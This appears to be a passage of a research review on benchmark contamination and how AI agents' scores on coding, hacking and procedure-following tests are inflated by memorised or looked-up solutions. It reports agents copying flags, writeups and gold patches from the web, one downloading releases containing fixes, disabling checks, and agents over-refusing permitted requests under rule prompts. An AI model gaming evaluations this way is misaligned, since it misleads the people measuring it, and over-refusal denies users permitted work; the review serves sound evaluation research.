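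The gain suggests that many of the original failures came from not having the procedure. It probably overstates the benefit for ordinary tasks, because the researchers discarded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Some skills also include working scripts, so part of the gain may come from better tools. About half of the attempts still failed with the skills available, often after the agent had opened them. Those failures could be errors of execution, but the agent could also have lacked the further knowledge needed to adapt general instructions to a particular case.

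The wording of a procedure also affects scores. SOPBench tests whether agents follow the rules of organisations such as banks, hotels and libraries when they handle customers' requests. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same rules in different forms. On the bank tasks, the score was 70.4% with the official prose and 86.4% with pseudocode. It reached 92.8% when a program also tracked the agent's place and showed it the part of the procedure it needed, although this step-by-step guidance made weak models perform worse. The steps were the same each time, so a low score with the prose version partly measures how well a model reads the prose.

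Giving agents a procedure can lower their success rate. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), agents with the SOPBench rules in their prompt correctly refused 94% of forbidden requests, but completed only 64% of permitted ones because they refused too many. When a program enforced the rules instead, agents completed 90% of permitted requests, close to their rate with no rules. The agents could evidently do the work, but misjudged when the rules allowed it.

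*One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that the best scores on SOP-Bench, a separate set of more than 2,000 tasks based on business procedures, range from 57% to 100% depending on the field. It proposes that vague instructions are a bigger obstacle than complicated ones. Most of these scores are based on the outcome, which an agent can sometimes get right while skipping a required check. *MANTRA* (2026) addresses this by turning a written manual into automatic checks on the steps the agent takes.

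### When the model already knows the procedure

Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Lawsen's test suggests that models could already produce the procedure for solving it. Adding that procedure to the prompt therefore gave them little new information. This weakens any claim that models cannot learn from instructions, but it fits Apple's view that they had trouble executing the procedure.

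Familiarity is a bigger problem when a model succeeds. The complete list of moves for a small Tower of Hanoi stack is also public, so a model can reproduce it without following the procedure. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) raises this concern and has models play one move at a time, giving them the puzzle's new state after each move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that exposure explains why a model they tested was nearly perfect on a 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

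Supplying an algorithm again made no difference when the experiment was repeated with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. But the supplied algorithm is a search that tries each legal move and goes back whenever a move cannot lead to a solution. Following it can take far more steps than the solution itself, and the model still has to discover which moves work. The experiment therefore does not show that models fail to follow a short, unfamiliar list of instructions.

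Randomly generated tasks avoid the problem of memorised answers, because no document contains Sinha and colleagues' dictionaries or Panda and colleagues' lists of sums. The prompt supplies everything specific to the task, so a model that can do each step but fails a long run has a problem with execution. Success shows only that a model can reliably repeat very familiar operations, such as looking up a word or adding two numbers. It does not show that the model could carry out a kind of attack it had never encountered.

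On realistic tasks, comparing scores with and without a written procedure doesn't show why a gain is small. In SkillsBench, where these procedures are called skills, they added 28.8 points in natural science, 18.9 in cybersecurity and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help least where pretraining already covers the methods well, but a small gain could also mean that the model cannot use the instructions. An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking the model to state the procedure before showing it the instructions. If the model can state it but still fails the task, it already had the knowledge and could not apply it. If it passes without the instructions, it may know the procedure or remember the solution, and the evaluator would have to rewrite the task to find out which.

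## How do published solutions enter training data, and what do models retain?

A model can memorise a solution only if some version of it was in the training data. Developers try to keep test tasks out, but the same solution often exists in many places and wordings, and most filters detect only close copies.

### From a solved task to a training corpus

Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites. Once its maintainers merge a bug fix, every later version contains the new code, and the release notes may describe the change. If the bug becomes a SWE-bench task, the benchmark's creators also publish the issue and the gold patch together, under an identifier such as django-11451. A web crawler can collect all of these pages, along with the original GitHub discussion. Some contain the whole fix, and others only a fact about it, such as the name of a new setting.

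Solutions to hacking challenges enter training data in a similar way. Players post writeups, and benchmark creators may publish the flags along with the challenges, as in the software package that Lee and colleagues found an agent installing. Exam questions spread through teaching material. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test that combines university-level questions with pictures, in the training data of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The images came mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and crawled documents. Anthropic could not determine how much this had helped the model, so it left MMMU-Pro out of its published results.

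Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from the MMLU exam. For 13.8% of them, the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3%. A crawler could easily pick up a question that is on the web, but its presence there does not prove that a given model trained on it.

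Test tasks can also enter training data during fine-tuning, because developers build fine-tuning sets from public collections and from examples generated by other models. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in a reinforcement learning dataset for Olmo 3. Olmo's developers had been reporting ZebraLogic scores, and have since fixed the error. Some developers may add test tasks on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard.

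### Canary strings, passwords and filters

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark creators put in their files so that developers can find and discard every document containing it. This method fails if developers don't search for the code, or if someone copies a task without it. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Google has chosen to filter benchmarks by other methods, which the post's author considers weaker. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce canary strings, so they must have trained on pages that contain them, but those pages could have been blog posts about evaluations rather than the test tasks.

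Benchmark creators can also password-protect their files so that crawlers cannot read them. A password does not hide solutions that were public before the benchmark existed, as all of SWE-bench's were, and it stops helping once a user posts the unlocked files.

The most common filter looks for runs of text that training documents share with test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a filter that searched for any shared run of eight tokens. It extended each match as far as possible and scored the overlap, giving rare phrases more weight. The filter deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, a total of 88,625 in the main count. In the worst dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched.

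These low rates are only partly reassuring because the filter mostly finds near-exact copies. Suppose a test asks, "What does FDW mean if the sender moved every letter three places forward?" and a blog says, "Shift FDW back by three and you get CAT." The blog gives away the answer but shares no eight-word run with the question. The developers acknowledge that their filter misses paraphrases and translations. They also removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, although they scanned for many more. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test items can go undetected by text matching and still raise scores.

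To measure what filters miss, Spiesberger and colleagues searched for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test task but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, using a model to judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for about 76% of the problems they tested from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and for all of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then applied several developers' published filters to the duplicates, and no single method removed more than 6.5%.

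It is debatable whether a perfect filter should remove all of these duplicates. One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning lists within lists into a single list. The matching training document is another function that does this, written differently. Deleting every such document would also delete ordinary programming lessons. The definition of a duplicate also covers examples that address a more general problem, so some duplicates are closer to a procedure than to a leaked answer.

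### OpenAI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repair tasks it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, contamination and faulty tests.

The first signs of contamination appeared when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these was django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It inferred that the task's code might be slightly older, and decided to add the parameter because the hidden tests would check for it.

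OpenAI attributes this to the model's memory of Django's release notes. Release notes can describe a change without giving its code, so a filter that looks for the issue or the gold patch could easily miss them. An experienced Django developer might also know about `edit_only`, and the model still had to write code that made it work, but it had a hint that the task did not supply.

OpenAI then used an automated probe to test what models remembered. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details it had not itself revealed. It could reword its questions, change the other model's general instructions or write the opening words of that model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the questioned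 model had revealed, from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and staff reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced parts of real fixes:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier django-11099. It recited details of the issue and the gold patch, including the line numbers. The fix stops usernames from ending in an invisible line break.
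- Claude Opus 4.5 received the identifier and a short description of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and function, and quoted the code that the patch removes, along with the comment above it.
- GPT-5.2 received the identifier django-11451 and part of the issue's title. It wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds to Django's login code.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the model put the two new lines in a different place. These lines make the function stop if there is no username. In the gold patch, they come after the code that looks for a username under another field name, such as email. GPT-5.2 had memorised the lines but put them before that code, a bug that would make Django reject valid logins on sites that use such a field. The model had labelled its answer approximate.

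These examples are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their fixes. They don't show how many, because OpenAI didn't publish a count. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of repair tasks. OpenAI's probe found contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

### Faulty tests are a separate problem

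OpenAI also found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. This figure measures flawed tasks, though it is sometimes mistaken for a contamination rate. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

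In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix does not need. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention. A programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One gold patch fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

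A faulty test lowers the score of a model that solves the task as described, and contamination can raise a score. The two problems can combine when a test requires an arbitrary name, because a model that remembers the name has a large advantage over an equally skilled model that does not. Success on a nearly impossible task can therefore be a sign of contamination, as it was with `edit_only`.

### Recall across the whole benchmark

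Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, give the counts missing from OpenAI's analysis. Before testing agents on a rewritten version of the benchmark's code, they tested what models could recall without seeing the code. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from broad to specific. A model first saw only the task's identifier and a few pieces. It had no access to the code, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained correct details that were not in the prompt. They then either revealed more of the issue or asked the model for more concrete details.

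The experts sorted the results into four categories: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or functions, recall of the repair logic, and recall of the patch or tests themselves. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled patch or test details on more than 18%.

The 18% figure is the better evidence of solution recall, because a model that knows Django well could often name the right file from the issue alone, without having seen the fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on benchmark tasks and up to 53% of the time on tasks from outside the benchmark. Even a specific line of code can be a good guess if the issue makes the fix nearly obvious. Running the same procedure on issues newer than the models' training data would show how often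 such guesses succeed.

### How contamination detectors work

Developers can search their own training data, but outsiders usually have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Chen et al. did this by asking models to reconstruct missing text, while other detectors use different signals.

One way to estimate memorisation is to remove the tools a task requires. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, and Anthropic believes some of its answers leaked into Claude Mythos Preview's pretraining data. Without tools or extended reasoning, the model answered 24.0% of questions correctly, but in some long responses it deduced the answer from other facts instead of recalling it. Among responses of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation.

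Another method hides part of a multiple-choice question. Reddy M and Karmakar showed six models their 513 MMLU questions with one wrong option masked, told them which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. In a separate test, they masked a word in the question. They flagged a question if the model supplied at least half of the option's wording or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of questions, which they interpret as widespread memorisation.

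That figure is probably much too high, because language models learn to predict missing words and can often fill in a blank in a sentence they have never seen. Exact reproduction of a wrong option is stronger evidence of memorisation, and happened 14.2% of the time, but some wrong options are predictable too. If three options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, false", the fourth is obvious. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option or word exactly, which the researchers attribute to an unusual form of memory. That result is also doubtful. In another of their experiments, the model scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their program may have misread its answers.

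Other detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to text, on the assumption that it is more confident about text it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors, including several of this kind. They fine-tuned a small model on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, and checked whether the detectors could tell the two halves apart. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random seen question above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. The best detector reached 89%, and several others about 73%.

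Wang and colleagues then gave the contaminated model brief reinforcement learning. Every detector became less accurate, even when the new training used only clean questions, but the boost to the model's scores remained. They trace the detectors' loss of accuracy to a part of the algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model's probabilities. A simpler training method without this limit did not hide the contamination, and adding the limit made detection harder.

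Most of the detectors performed close to chance on models that were already good at reasoning before they were contaminated. These models had also become more confident about the unseen questions, because these resembled the ones they had trained on. Detectors that look for a gap in confidence between seen and unseen questions therefore miss contamination that raises confidence on both.

Testing a model on slightly changed questions can also fail to detect leaked data. Djiré and colleagues used the measure of memorisation advantage described earlier and got low scores for Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections of software bugs that researchers had long suspected of leaking. They suggest that models may have generalised from the data. But a model can also get a low score because it remembers a key step, as with the FDW puzzle, or because it does badly on the original question and so has little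 accuracy to lose.

Song's method compares answers from isolated sessions. A model solves the same problem several times, each time with a fresh conversation and a clean copy of the code. Song assumes that a memorised patch will come out the same every time, while reasoning will produce some variety. The score is

contamination = 0.5 × G + 0.3 × A + 0.2 × (1 − S)

where G is the average similarity to the gold patch, A is how closely the model's patches agree with each other, and S is how much their similarity to the gold patch varies. A score of 0.6 or more counts as contaminated.

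Song ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine SWE-bench Verified tasks. On django-11451 and django-11099, the model gave the same patch all five times, without any analysis and in about five seconds. These two tasks scored 1.00 and 0.96, a third scored 0.64, and the other six scored between 0.37 and 0.53. Song concludes that the method separates recall from reasoning perfectly on this small sample.

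The formula makes some of this separation likely. If a model writes the same patch every time, A is 1 and S is 0, so the score is already 0.5, and a similarity of only 0.2 to the gold patch raises it to the threshold. A capable model could easily reach the threshold on a small bug with one natural fix. On the third task, the patches were almost identical to each other but only 28% similar to the gold patch. Song suggests that the model had memorised some other solution, but it may have made the same mistake each time.

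The issue text may also contain the fix. When Gemini recited django-11099, its version of the issue included the corrected pattern. If that version is accurate, Opus 4.6 could have copied the fix from the issue it was given. Song cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the issue or its comments contained the solution for about a third of successful patches.

### Retaining a solution without using it

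The Astropy fix that Claude Opus 4.5 recited for OpenAI was among Song's nine tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the problem and wrote five different patches, with an average similarity of 0.30 to the gold patch. In separate runs with the code available, none of its five patches passed the tests. Song treats the earlier contamination label as a false positive for Opus 4.6. However, Opus 4.6 may also retain the fix but produce it only when asked. Song never asked the model to recite the fix, so the experiment cannot rule this out.

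Anthropic uses a Claude model to compare each finished patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the solver had memorised the gold patch. The model gives weight to distinctive comments and to identical code where other approaches exist, and discounts overlap that any competent programmer would produce. Despite filtering its training data, Anthropic found signs of memorisation in all three versions of SWE-bench that it checked. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own fix, and only then seemed to recall the gold patch, reproducing that patch's exact helper functions. Comparing the final patches would attribute that pass to memory even if the model's own fix had already worked.

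The `edit_only` case is better evidence that a model used what it remembered, because GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning before adding it, and the tests required that parameter. Still, OpenAI would have had to run the model without that memory to know whether it would have failed.

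## How much do public solutions raise scores?

Proof that a model has memorised solutions doesn't show how many points they add to its score. To estimate this, researchers have compared tasks that have public solutions with tasks that don't, blocked or allowed access to the solutions, and traced each pass back to its source.

### Archived challenges and live competitions

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents during live competitions, before writeups appear. All the agents enter a competition as a single team, so they don't fill the scoreboard with extra entries. A program between the agents and the competition's server forwards the first correct flag for each challenge and checks any later ones itself. It also hides each agent's solves from the others, so every agent starts every challenge from scratch.

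The researchers entered five online competitions in July and August 2025. They used three models, each with two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. For comparison, the same agents attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023. The models' training data ends between April 2024 and early 2025, after the NYU CTF Bench challenges and before the live competitions.

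| Model | Scaffold | Archived challenges | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

If public solutions caused the whole difference, more than half of the archived solves would have depended on them. But the live challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked this by comparing the events' weights on CTFtime, a site that lists competitions and weights them based on participation, results and community votes. The average weight was 31.6 for the archived events and 39.6 for the live ones, which suggests that the live events were somewhat harder.

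UIUCTF and SekaiCTF account for the live competitions' higher average weight. The other three live competitions have weights of about 25, below the archived average, yet the agents still did worse on them than on the archived competitions. The published percentages imply a total of 66 solves across the six combinations, each tested on 176 live challenges, and the rankings show that at least seven of those solves came from UIUCTF and SekaiCTF. The other three competitions therefore account for at most 59 solves in 648 tries, or 9.1%.

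However, a weight describes a whole event, which can include trivial and very hard challenges. In the logs from the archived challenges, agents succeeded in 116 of 1,791 attempts at qualifying-round challenges (6.5%) and 42 of 1,233 attempts at final-round challenges (3.4%). Both groups had been public for years, although final-round challenges may have fewer writeups. A difference in difficulty could therefore nearly halve the success rate, enough to account for most of the gap between archived and live challenges. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive because they could not separate difficulty from contamination.

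The small budget may also have made memory more valuable. Of the failed attempts on archived challenges, 45% ended because the agent had spent its $3. An agent that remembers the key step needs fewer commands, so it is more likely to finish before the money runs out. With a larger budget, an agent without that memory might also solve the challenge.

The live scores are also well out of date. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* reports that the top team at the Insomni'hack competition, a human team using AI tools, solved 27 of 30 challenges. That result is not directly comparable with CTFusion's 6.3%, but it makes the CTFusion scores a poor guide to what current agents can do in a live contest. The gap between scores on archived and live challenges may also have changed.

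### When agents can search the web

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the archived challenges again. Its average success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solves to 130 across the three models. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them, the agent copied a flag from a public source, and in the other eight it used a writeup to solve the challenge. If nearly all of these cases led to a solve, they account for the entire gain of 62, although the agent might have solved some of the challenges without cheating.

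This result depends heavily on the agent's instructions, which required every plan to begin with a web search. The experiment shows what can happen when an evaluator tells an agent to search the web, but not how often agents look up solutions unprompted.

Some of the searches were also legitimate. For the target_practice challenge, the agent searched for common types of CTF challenge and read a general guide to exploiting programs. It then examined the program it was given, found a function that prints the flag, and made the program jump to it. The version of D-CIPHER without web search solved the challenge in much the same way, so the search was probably unnecessary.

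CAISI's audit gives a better idea of how often agents look up solutions during ordinary evaluations. CAISI used a language model to search old evaluation logs for cheating, and people checked every successful case it reported. Hamin and Edelman found successful lookups in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. They call these lower bounds because the tool can miss cases. On Cybench, CAISI found three successful lookups by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by the other models, most of which were older or weaker. Lookup may become more common as agents improve, since it takes some skill to find the right page and pick out the answer.

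Evaluators often have a practical reason to allow internet access. CAISI allowed it during SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software a task required, but this also let o3 download newer releases that contained the fix.

A search can also contaminate a result without giving away the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination in agents that answer questions by browsing. At the mildest level, search results reveal only the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. The agent still has to find the answer, but it now knows what to search for. At the most serious level, a page contains both the question and its answer.

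### Telling an agent to ignore what it knows

Evaluators can't switch off a model's memory as they can its internet access, so Lee and colleagues used a prompt instead. They added "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" to D-CIPHER's prompt and told the agent to rely only on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1 went from 26 solves to 17, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23 to 18. Together they fell from 49 solves out of 360 to 35, a relative drop of 29%.

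Lee and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the loss of remembered solutions, but the wording of the instruction leaves other explanations open. Taken literally, it forbids the model to use anything it learned in pretraining, including what a buffer overflow is or how to write Python. The researchers meant to allow ordinary security knowledge, but a cautious model might avoid a standard technique because it had learned it from a writeup. Some of the lost solves could therefore have come from a general procedure.

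The instruction could also have had too little effect. A model can't reliably tell which of its ideas come from a particular writeup, so it may use a remembered step without recognising it. In that case, memory would have contributed more than 14 solves. The researchers also wanted the instruction to discourage searches for existing solutions, so the drop doesn't isolate recall even if the model obeyed.

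The difference could also be due to chance. If every result were independent, a difference at least this large would arise about one time in ten with no real effect. Comparing the two versions challenge by challenge or repeating the runs would give a sharper test, but Lee and colleagues report only the totals.

### Tracing each flag to its source

Another approach is to establish where the flag came from in each successful run, which Milner and colleagues did with a system called CTF-ABACUS. They ran six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. All six used D-CIPHER, again with a limit of $3 per attempt. After discarding 47 runs they could not evaluate, they had 1,388 attempts and 1,056 recovered flags.

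D-CIPHER has one agent that plans and others that carry out commands, so CTF-ABACUS first merges their records into a single sequence in time order. Each step consists of an action and what the agent saw as a result. A language model then labels each step with a technique and a phase of the attack, such as gathering information, analysing a weakness or exploiting it. To classify a solve, the system finds two moments:

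- the first step that genuinely exploits the target
- the first appearance of the flag, and whether it appeared in the environment, in an outside source or only in the agent's reasoning

If the flag came from the target after an exploit, the solve counted as genuine. If it came from the target without an exploit, the system recorded an undemonstrated exploit, which usually meant the flag was already exposed. A flag from an outside source counted as looked up. When a flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning, human reviewers decided whether the agent had derived it, recalled it or obtained it in some other way.

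| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack the agent carried out | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed in the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Exposed flags outnumber recalled and looked-up flags combined by almost nine to one. So in these benchmarks, careless setup produced far more unsupported flags than public writeups did, at least among the cases that an audit can detect.

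The classification seems fairly reliable. Because Claude and GPT models were among the agents under test, the researchers used one judge from each family and compared the results. Security researchers also re-examined 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts. If about 13% of the 151 exposed flags were misclassified, that would be about 20 flags, too few to change the comparison with recall and lookup.

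The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. Cybench also had the lowest success rate, so a low score does not mean that the successes are sound. Counting only flags from an executed attack would lower each model's overall score by about 17 to 23 percentage points and change the ranking. But this rule would also exclude the 115 derived flags, which the agents obtained legitimately, so it is too strict a correction for contamination.

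### Why the two hacking studies differ

CTFusion's results could mean that public solutions account for more than half of archived solves, while CTF-ABACUS attributes only 1.6% of flags to recall or lookup. The studies measured different things and tested different models on mostly different challenges.

The gap between archived and live scores combines every advantage an agent has on old challenges. The agent might remember the flag, the key weakness or only that a certain tool works, and the old challenges might also be easier than the live ones. CTF-ABACUS checks only where the flag came from, so an agent that remembers the weakness but still attacks the target and reads the flag falls into the table's first row.

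Lee and colleagues define following a writeup as cheating, but CTF-ABACUS counts the solve as genuine if the agent carries out the writeup's steps against the target. It classes a solve as a lookup only when the agent copies the flag.

Milner and colleagues also didn't require agents to search the web. In the two shortcut cases they describe in detail, DeepSeek V4 Pro recalled a flag and Claude Opus 4.8 found one online, each after a connection failed. Agents may fall back on recall or lookup mainly when they can't solve a task the normal way. If so, they will do both more often on a benchmark with broken servers than on a well-maintained one.

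The two results are therefore compatible. Published solutions may help agents mostly through remembered steps, which CTF-ABACUS does not count, or the gap in CTFusion may be mostly due to differences in difficulty. The nine recalled flags are best treated as a minimum, because a model can recall a flag and then write a plausible derivation of it, so the 115 derived flags could include a few more. The audit does not estimate how often agents remembered the method they used to get the 770 flags from executed attacks.

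### Would a remembered attack pass the audit?

In the Cybench challenge whose writeup Claude Opus 4.8 found online, the intended solution is to notice that a website's version history is public, download it, restore an earlier version and read the flag from a file. If the website had been reachable, an agent that remembered this solution from training would have downloaded the history, restored the right version and read the file. CTF-ABACUS would have recorded a genuine solve, because it would have found a real exploit followed by a flag from the target.

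That verdict is correct by Milner and colleagues' definition, because they set out to check whether an agent carried out an attack, and this one did. They use "recalled" only for flags that come from memory. Their judges label most of the trajectory from actions and results alone, so a remark such as "I know this challenge" would not affect those labels. A separate step reads the agent's reasoning to discard false exploits and recalled flags.

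The shape of the trajectory also doesn't show whether an agent recalled a solution or worked it out. Milner and colleagues measured how steadily each agent advanced from one phase of an attack to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Genuine solves averaged 0.80 and shortcuts 0.50, but a steady advance could reflect either skill or prior knowledge of the route. Similarly, an agent may skip the search for a weakness because it remembers the solution or because, like an expert, it recognises a common weakness.

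Other audits have the same limitation. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested agents on practice machines that people use to learn hacking, including Metasploitable 2, which has many public walkthroughs. It graded progress with checklists and transcript review, and acknowledges that neither can show whether an agent reasoned its way to a successful action or recalled it. The kinds of cheating that CAISI reports, such as fetching a writeup or disabling a check, all appear in the log, but recall may leave no trace there.

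An audit can therefore rule out passes in which the agent carried out no attack. Replaying a remembered attack shows that the agent can connect to the server, write a working script and deal with errors, whereas recalling the flag does not. To find out whether the agent could have devised the attack itself, an evaluator has to change the conditions, for example by rewriting the challenge so that the remembered steps fail.

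### Estimates for software repair

Nearly every archived software repair task has a public fix, so researchers need another way to form a comparison group. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training sets usually contain recent copies of a project's code instead of its full history. A model therefore probably saw a bug fix that was still in the code shortly before the model's training cutoff, but may not have seen one that developers had removed or rewritten by then.

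BenchChecker applies two tests. The first checks whether the project was in the training data. It gives the model the beginnings of snippets that recur in the project's code and measures how often the model produces a rare word that the context doesn't give away. If the rate is higher than it would be for unfamiliar projects, the project counts as seen. The second test compares the gold patch with the project's code at the training cutoff. If the comparison is inconclusive, BenchChecker puts the later code into the old version and runs the task's unit tests. On three open models whose training data is public, the two tests together achieved an AUROC of about 0.9.

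Every closed model in the study passed the first test for every project. The second test therefore determined which tasks to remove, and it depends only on the training cutoff and the project's history. For the Claude 4 models, 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified remained.

Wu and colleagues then recalculated scores from the public leaderboard using only the remaining tasks. The scores of the ten best entries fell by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms, and the score of GPT-4, from 2023, fell by 42.5%. But the second test removed a larger share of the easy tasks than of the hard ones, so some of the drop comes from the remaining tasks being harder. For the Claude 4 models, it kept 57 of the 194 tasks that take a programmer less than 15 minutes, and 25 of the 42 that take one to four hours. The last column below corrects for this by giving each level of difficulty the same weight as in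 the full benchmark.

| Model and scaffold | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Remaining tasks, original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best entry) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Doubao-Seed, TRAE | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |

The correction shrinks Doubao-Seed's drop from about four points to about one, and GPT-5's from seven to four. GPT-4 still loses about seven of its 22 points. If BenchChecker sorted the tasks correctly, exposure to the fix seems to have added at most a few points to the scores of the strongest 2025 entries.

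Wu and colleagues report that contamination matters most on difficult bugs, because all ten leading entries lost more than 20% of their score on tasks of one to four hours. But this group contains few tasks. Doubao-Seed solved 19 of the 42 tasks, and nine of the 25 that remained, so two more solves would have almost closed the gap. The ten entries also share the same tasks and mostly use models from one family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be.

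The sorting could bias the estimate in either direction. Fixes that developers later rewrote were also public, so a model may remember them, which would make the estimate too low. But developers may be more likely to rewrite complicated code, and bugs in that code may be harder to fix even within the same time band, which would make the estimate too high.

The estimated effect has shrunk over time, from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better, which is plausible because a model that can fix most bugs unaided gains little from remembering a fix. This would hold even if newer models remembered more fixes than their predecessors did, so the decline is not evidence that models memorise less.

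A model can fail a task even if it has seen the fix. On 30 tasks, all ten leading entries failed although BenchChecker judged that their models had seen the fix. In 16 of these, the agents did not locate the faulty code. One task needed a single-line change to a function that names time zones, but an agent edited a different function.

### Closing off lookup in software repair

Newer agents look up fixes much more often than one would expect from CAISI's logs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks. Access to the fixes therefore raised its score by about 114 tasks, or 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.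 That gain is about a third of the number of tasks on which the model copied a solution.

Dan and colleagues cite a similar result from another team that repaired the same benchmark. When that team blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. The 15 new passes are a rough measure of how much results vary between runs for unrelated reasons, and that variation is far too small to explain the 186 new failures.

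SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a revised set of 642 tasks with what its creators call a locked protocol. While working, an agent can connect only to the server that runs the model. Web tools are off, and the project's stored history no longer contains the fix. When the agent finishes, the evaluator applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there.

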